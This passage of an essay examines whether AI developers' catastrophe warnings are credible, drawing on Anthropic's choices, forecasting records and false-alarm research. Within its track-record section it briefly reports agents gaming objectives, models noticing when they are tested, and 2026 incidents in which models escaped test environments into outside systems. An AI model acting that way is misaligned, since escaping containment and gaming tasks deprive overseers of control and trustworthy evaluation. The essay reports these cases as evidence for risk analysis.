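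The refusal shows that Anthropic cared about those two restrictions, but a company could oppose mass surveillance on principle without believing that AI might kill everyone, and another could believe in that danger and still sell to the army. But Amodei's argument about weapons bears on safety. He said that frontier models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, which is an awkward thing to say about one's own product and doesn't advertise its power.

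The appeals court's ruling doesn't affect any of this, because Anthropic could have been sincere and still lost. The majority decided that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

### Warning while building faster

The test of conduct is hardest to apply to a developer that calls its technology a threat to humanity and keeps improving it. Amodei agreed with most of what Coxon said and then, as paddo points out, published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), The Straits Times' report on the resignation, notes that Anthropic had also dropped its promise to pause if it could not control the risks.

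Coxon describes the defence fairly. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. A company at the frontier can also study the most capable models, hire people who might otherwise work for a careless rival, and be heard by governments.

Whether a developer can credibly warn of catastrophe while still building AI depends on what would happen if it stopped. Suppose, for illustration, that it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if careless rivals lead and 15% if it leads instead. It should then keep building, even though it fears catastrophe. But its progress also makes its rivals hurry. If that adds six percentage points to the risk, the total is 21%, slightly higher than if it had stopped. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the people who estimate them for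 a developer have jobs and shares that depend on the answer.

Coxon objects that a private company shouldn't be taking this gamble for everyone. He argues that trying to solve alignment at top speed requires "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he is optimistic that the companies could coordinate instead. His argument has force because every developer can justify racing by calling its rivals reckless, and if three companies all do this, at least one of them is probably more reckless than it thinks.

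Continuing to build AI is poor evidence that a company's warnings are insincere, because a company that thought building was justified despite the danger would keep building, and so would one that thought the danger was nonsense. Choices on which the two companies would differ are better evidence. A company that believed its own warnings would probably say in advance what would make it stop, support rules that burden it as much as its rivals, and let outsiders check that it kept its word. Anthropic has done better on outside checks than on saying when it would stop.

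### Track records

Some AI warnings have come with dates that have since passed. In November 2014 Elon Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, nothing had happened that most people would recognise as what he meant. Before the 2024 elections, many experts feared that AI-generated fakes would mislead voters on a huge scale. Meta later said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the major elections. Meta has an interest in that finding, but other researchers also found little sign that fakes had changed election results.

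Other cases are mixed. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in the missing steps for people who wanted to make biological weapons. That period ended in July 2026, and no such attack has come to light, but his warning was about AI's abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give novices meaningful help. This supports his forecast only modestly, because Anthropic was judging its own model.

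Several warnings have held up well. In 2016, before Anthropic existed, Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described AI agents that find ways to score highly without doing the intended task, or that cause damage because nobody told them not to. Both are now routine problems. Researchers also warned for years that capable models would notice when someone was testing them. Coxon told Mills that this had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

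The best-known example is a series of 2026 incidents in which models entered outside systems during tests. Safety researchers had long argued that a capable agent might leave its test environment while pursuing a goal, and that developers' precautions would have gaps. Both happened, at more than one company. The incidents should make people take warnings about containment more seriously, and they contradict Jones' claim that none of the industry's alarms has come to pass. They are much weaker evidence for predictions of extinction, because a model that recklessly pursues its assigned task is different from one whose goal is to seize power. Condon reports that in the cases involving government websites, the agents did not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information.

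A fair way to judge forecasters is to collect their predictions in advance and score all of them, because anyone can produce an impressive list of hits or misses by choosing what to include. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with a tournament on threats to humanity. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put the median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. When the institute later scored the short-term questions, it found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. But the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so neither the more worried nor the less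 worried forecasters can yet cite their record as proof that they are right.

A claim should also be judged by the record of the person making it. Jones lists Bill Gates' 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's hopes for the metaverse, and Musk's promise to put a man on Mars. These are good reasons to doubt technology executives who promise wonders, but they have almost no bearing on a 2026 warning from Evan Hubinger, who made none of them. Many warnings can't be scored yet. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that a failed prediction before 2043.

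### False alarms

People may stop responding to warnings if too many of them come to nothing. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which he told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. They were less afraid the next time he threatened them.

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in recent decades were false alarms, but the share varied from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Other differences between the areas could be partly responsible, but Simmons and Sutter adjusted for many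 of the obvious ones, such as tornado strength and time of day.

Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), surveyed people in South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 had prompted evacuation orders and then largely missed the state. The false alarms had little effect on whether people said they would leave the next time. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days, so they can see that the forecasters had good reasons for the warning and that the storm happened to turn.

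As with a hurricane warning, an AI developer can show the reasons for its warning if it chooses to. But unlike with hurricanes or tornadoes, people rarely find out whether an AI warning was a false alarm. They know within the hour whether a tornado has arrived, but when a company releases a model it had called dangerous and nothing terrible happens, the warning may have been wrong, the safeguards may have worked, or the harm may come later. The millennium bug is the classic example. Programmers spent years fixing software that couldn't handle the year 2000, little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that there had never been a problem.

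It isn't clear that AI warnings have tired the public out. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, despite three years of alarming headlines. Trust in AI companies is low, but in August 2026 Amodei denied that warnings were the main reason. He said that people have suspected companies and governments of trying to cheat them for decades, and that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This explanation conveniently excuses his own warnings, but he also admits something that few chief executives would volunteer.

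Anyone who takes unlikely disasters seriously will raise some false alarms. If a forecaster correctly gives ten separate dangers a 10% chance each, about nine of them won't happen. A listener who stops trusting her after the ninth is making a mistake, because her record is consistent with her forecasts. But if she had said each time that disaster was coming, nine failures out of ten would be a good reason to stop listening.

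Including a probability can make a warning more credible. In Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), volunteers used forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. More false alarms made them trust the advice less and follow it less often, though the effect was modest. Telling them the probability of freezing increased their trust and improved their decisions, and it helped more than reducing false alarms did. Forecasters can calculate the chance of ice from thousands of similar nights, whereas Hubinger had no such record for his 10%. But listeners can learn from even a rough number that he thinks humanity will probably survive, which they couldn't learn from "AI could kill us all".
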